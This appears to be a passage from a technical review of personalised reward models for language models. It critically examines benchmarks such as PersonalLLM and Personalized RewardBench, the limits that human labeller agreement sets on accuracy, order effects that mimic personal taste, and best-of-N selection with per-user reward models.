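Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on individual users' comparisons, but only to measure how long it took. For each test question, they reset the model, trained it for three steps on the user's four comparisons and used it to score the two answers. This took 6.2 to 9.7 times as long as test-time training. They didn't report its accuracy, and even if they had, four comparisons would have been too few to test the method fairly.

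A fairer test could use the same half-billion-weight model as Wang and colleagues. It takes up about 1 GB at 16 bits per weight, so complete copies for the five TL;DR raters would need only 5 GB. Each rater has more than 5,000 training comparisons, enough to train the copies on subsets of increasing size and compare them with personal heads fitted to the same data.

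## Whether the scores reflect real people's preferences

Even a fair test of personal heads against full per-user fine-tuning would not show whether the more accurate model leads to answers people like. Pairwise accuracy measures only how often a model ranks two existing answers the way a user did. It doesn't measure side effects, such as the loss of safety that Dong and colleagues measured, and it counts every comparison equally, however strongly the user preferred one answer.

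Suppose a user is almost indifferent in eight of ten comparisons and feels strongly about the other two. A model that predicts only those eight choices correctly has 80% accuracy. A model that predicts the two strong preferences and four of the other choices correctly has 60% accuracy, but would probably serve this user better. Accuracy can also be high because the test users' tastes happen to suit the model's design.

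### Simulated users that suit a linear head

Each PersonalLLM user's score for a response is a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores, so a linear head could represent every user perfectly if the trunk's features included those scores. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, which LoRe also requires of its heads.

Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Smaller values of α concentrate the weight on fewer reward models. At α = 0.05, the setting in their personalisation experiments, a user's largest weight averages at least 0.7. Most users therefore resemble one of ten types, and a method can do well by identifying each user's type.

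Real tastes can be harder to fit. Someone who likes a moderate amount of detail might prefer an answer with a detail score of 5 to answers with scores of 2 and 9. No single weight on detail gives this ranking, because the reward either rises or falls from 2 to 9. A linear head could express this preference only if the shared layers also produced another feature, such as the score's distance from 5.

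Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The similarity score was 0.839 out of 1, higher than for any language model in the study that introduced the measure. But the score compares how each population's answers are distributed on one question at a time. If the same share of both populations chooses each option, they match perfectly on that question, even if the simulated users combine opinions in ways that no real person does. The score therefore cannot show that one person's choices follow a weighted sum.

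### Answers written for or against a user's rubric

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to build a test in which the better answer depends on the person. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, from an existing dataset that also contains the users' earlier posts. Each question has a rubric of about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question. The prompt for the preferred answer listed the rubric's points as things the user expected, and the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as things to avoid.

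Five annotators then shared the work of rating the answers from 1 to 5. On the rubric, preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers in each pair differ only in how well they fit the user. The annotators applied the rubrics, and nobody asked the users which answer they preferred.

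The two kinds of quality overlap in one example, where a user asks whether to tell their supervisor that they are bored with their PhD. The rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The preferred answer recommends an open conversation. The rejected one suggests changing the research focus and doesn't mention the supervisor, so most people would probably find it worse.

A model can therefore do well without knowing anything about the user. The table shows pairwise accuracy for some of the models.

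| Model | Information about the user | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Rubric and past posts | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | None | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B, a general reward model | None | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Pooled model, Llama 3B | None | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Pooled model, Llama 8B | Profile | 60.7% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| GPO, Llama 8B | Profile | 60.6% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
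| VPL, Llama 8B | Profile | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| PAL, Llama 8B | Profile | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |

Among the models that Ma and colleagues trained, the pooled model on the smaller Llama did best. However, they describe it inconsistently, and it may have received some user information. Changing the base model affected the pooled model's accuracy more than adding a profile did.

The low scores for PAL and VPL are weak evidence about the original methods. Both normally learn about a user from that person's comparisons, but here each user had only one question. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced PAL's fitted user weights with a small network that predicts them from the user's recent posts. They also added a text description of the user to VPL's input. They trained both models on Chatbot Arena data, using user descriptions that a language model had written. The scores measure how well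 these altered versions infer preferences from text and transfer to a new dataset. No model in the benchmark fits a head to a new user's comparisons.

Writing style also partly predicts which answers were preferred. A simple classifier that saw only how often an answer used words such as "the" and "of" distinguished preferred from rejected answers with 61% to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues consider this low enough to rule out a shortcut based on style, but several of the trained reward models scored no higher. In support of their view, rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six general reward models by at most about two percentage points.

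### Predicting the quality of selected answers

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores help a language model produce better answers. They had a small language model write 16 answers to each question, used each of six general reward models to choose one, and had a larger language model grade the choices against the user's rubric. They repeated the test after training the small model by reinforcement learning with each reward model.

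The rank correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the answers was 0.26 when the models were used to select answers and 0.37 when they were used for training. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. But with only six models, a random ranking would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest benchmark score but came second in both tests. Ma and colleagues emphasise other measures that give more weight to the top ranks. These are high mainly because InternLM2-7B came first every time.

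None of the six models received information about the user, so the experiment does not show whether personalising a reward model improves the final answers. The grader also used the rubrics that the benchmark was built from, which could make the two rankings agree more with each other than either would with a ranking by the users.

### How often people agree

Even a perfect model cannot always predict choices that are partly random. In the TL;DR training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers and the hardest comparisons, to about 85%.

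People who all have the same taste could still agree only 72% of the time if they sometimes choose wrongly. If each person picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree with probability 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72. A pooled model could then reach 83% accuracy, and no personal model could do better. People with consistent but different tastes would also agree 72% of the time if 17% of them disagreed with the majority on each pair. A pooled model could again reach 83%, but a perfect personal model could reach 100%.

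The limit may be lower if some pairs are much harder than others. Labellers who always agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest would also agree 72% of the time, but no model could predict more than 72% of their choices.

Researchers would have to show people the same pair twice to separate these cases. Dong and colleagues list the TL;DR workers' consistency as unknown, while their simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction. They argue that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, based partly on the reliability of questionnaires, a related but different measure. If a person repeats 90% of their choices and all pairs are equally hard, a perfect model could predict about 95% of that person's choices.

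Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and a user's consistency. If users were 90% consistent, that gap would be 26 points on TL;DR. A better pooled model might close much of it, though, because theirs was far less accurate than always choosing the majority's preference would have been.

The TL;DR labellers are also a selected group. Stiennon and colleagues kept only applicants who agreed with them often enough during training, and later dismissed the lowest performers. This would have removed careless workers, but also some people with unusual tastes.

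### Noise that looks like taste

With few comparisons, random choices can look like a personal taste. Suppose someone who does not care about length chooses at random between a long and a short answer ten times. They have a 34% chance of picking the same length at least seven times. A head fitted to those choices would learn a preference for that length that the person does not have.

If a user's head has fit random choices, a large enough set of held-out comparisons would reveal the error, because random choices do not keep following the same pattern. Habits unrelated to an answer's content are harder to detect. If an interface usually shows the longer answer first and a user tends to pick the first answer, the head will learn to give long answers higher scores for that user. It will then predict held-out choices from the same interface well, but fail when the order changes.

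*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports that the judge making choices for simulated students sometimes changed its answer when the display order changed. This effect caused part of the variation between questions within a session, which accounted for 48.3% of the variation in the scores fitted to these choices. Differences between student profiles accounted for 31.7%.

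*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends methods that treat disagreement between annotators as signal rather than noise. This makes sense for disagreements that persist when annotators choose again. Repeating some comparisons with the two responses in reverse order would show how many disagreements persist. Having 100 annotators repeat five comparisons each would be enough to estimate their average consistency to within about four percentage points.

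### Choosing the best of many answers

In use, a reward model often has to choose from more than two answers. A larger set is more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also a poor one that the model overrates. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) studied this with five writing tasks and the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories in each. For each request, a language model with four billion weights wrote up to 30 candidates based on the user's earlier writing, and a reward model chose one. Zhang and He compared a pooled reward model with separate ones, each with its own LoRA and output layers on a smaller language model.

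They approximate the expected quality of the chosen answer from N candidates as

μ + ρσc√(ln N)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' quality, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality. Going from 5 to 30 candidates increases the gain over a random choice by 45%. If ρ is zero, extra candidates do not help, and if it is negative, they make the result worse.

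Both kinds of reward model often failed. For paper titles, the pooled model's scores correlated negatively with quality on 46% of requests, and the separate models' scores did so on 37%. For product reviews, the separate models gave almost constant or uninformative scores for 25% of users, while the pooled model did so for none.

The table shows the quality of the answer chosen from 30 candidates when the prompt contained both examples of the user's writing and a description of their style. Quality means ROUGE, the overlap between the answer's words and what the user actually wrote.

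| Task | Random choice | Pooled model | Separate models | Separate models with variance | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.376 | 0.316 | 0.460 | 0.531 | 0.594 |
| Paper titles | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.689 |
| Abstracts | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.418 | 0.441 | 0.456 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.262 | 0.286 | 0.303 |
| Product reviews | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.352 |

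For headlines, choosing from 30 candidates with the pooled model gave a worse result than taking one at random. The separate models did better than the pooled model on all five tasks, but they did worse than it on product reviews when the prompt contained only examples of the user's writing.

An overall measure can hide these failures. On headlines, the separate models' scores correlated with ROUGE at 0.79 over all the data, but at only about 0.09 among candidates for the same request. The higher correlation probably reflects differences between users and requests, which do not help to choose an answer.

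Zhang and He improved the separate models by having them predict a variance σ² as well as a score μ. For a candidate with true score y, the loss is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The gradient for the score is (μ − y)/σ². If the error is 0.2, raising σ² from 0.01 to 0.04 reduces the gradient from 20 to 5. Examples that the model cannot predict therefore have less influence on its scores. A second term in the loss trains the model to separate the best candidates from weaker ones. The final choice uses only the predicted score, because also using the variance did not help. With both changes, the models closed 51% to 84% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice.

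The gain required a lot of data from each user. On headlines, training on half of each user's data removed about three quarters of it. In another test, Zhang and He removed the LoRA, leaving small personal output layers on a frozen language model, and the share of the gap closed fell from 49.1% to 17.3%. Park and colleagues also found a weak result at the 100% cut. In both cases the trunk had never learned from preferences or quality scores, so neither result applies to a trunk trained on other users' data before freezing.

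### Text overlap instead of stated preferences

The scores in this experiment measure how similar a text is to the user's own writing, but the user may prefer to read something else. If a user wrote "Council approves new bridge", the headline "Council approves new tax" shares three of its four words, while "City backs new bridge plan" shares two. ROUGE scores the first headline higher, although it reports a different decision.

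Zhang and He repeated the headline test with a measure based on meaning. The models with variance still did best, at 0.392 against 0.372 for a random choice, but the ordinary separate models fell below random, to 0.362. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also found that a personalised ranking model chose better than four general reward models on all nine of its datasets, with up to 64 candidates. It also measured quality by text overlap, so its results do not establish what users would prefer.

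Studies that ask people directly have a different weakness, which is that participants may prefer personalised answers because they are better in general, not because they suit the individual. Participants chose personalised answers 67% of the time in the evaluation by Shenfeld and colleagues and 62% in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026). The answers in the second study appear to have been tailored to invented people, not to the participants who judged them. A stricter test would show each person one answer personalised for them and another personalised for someone else.
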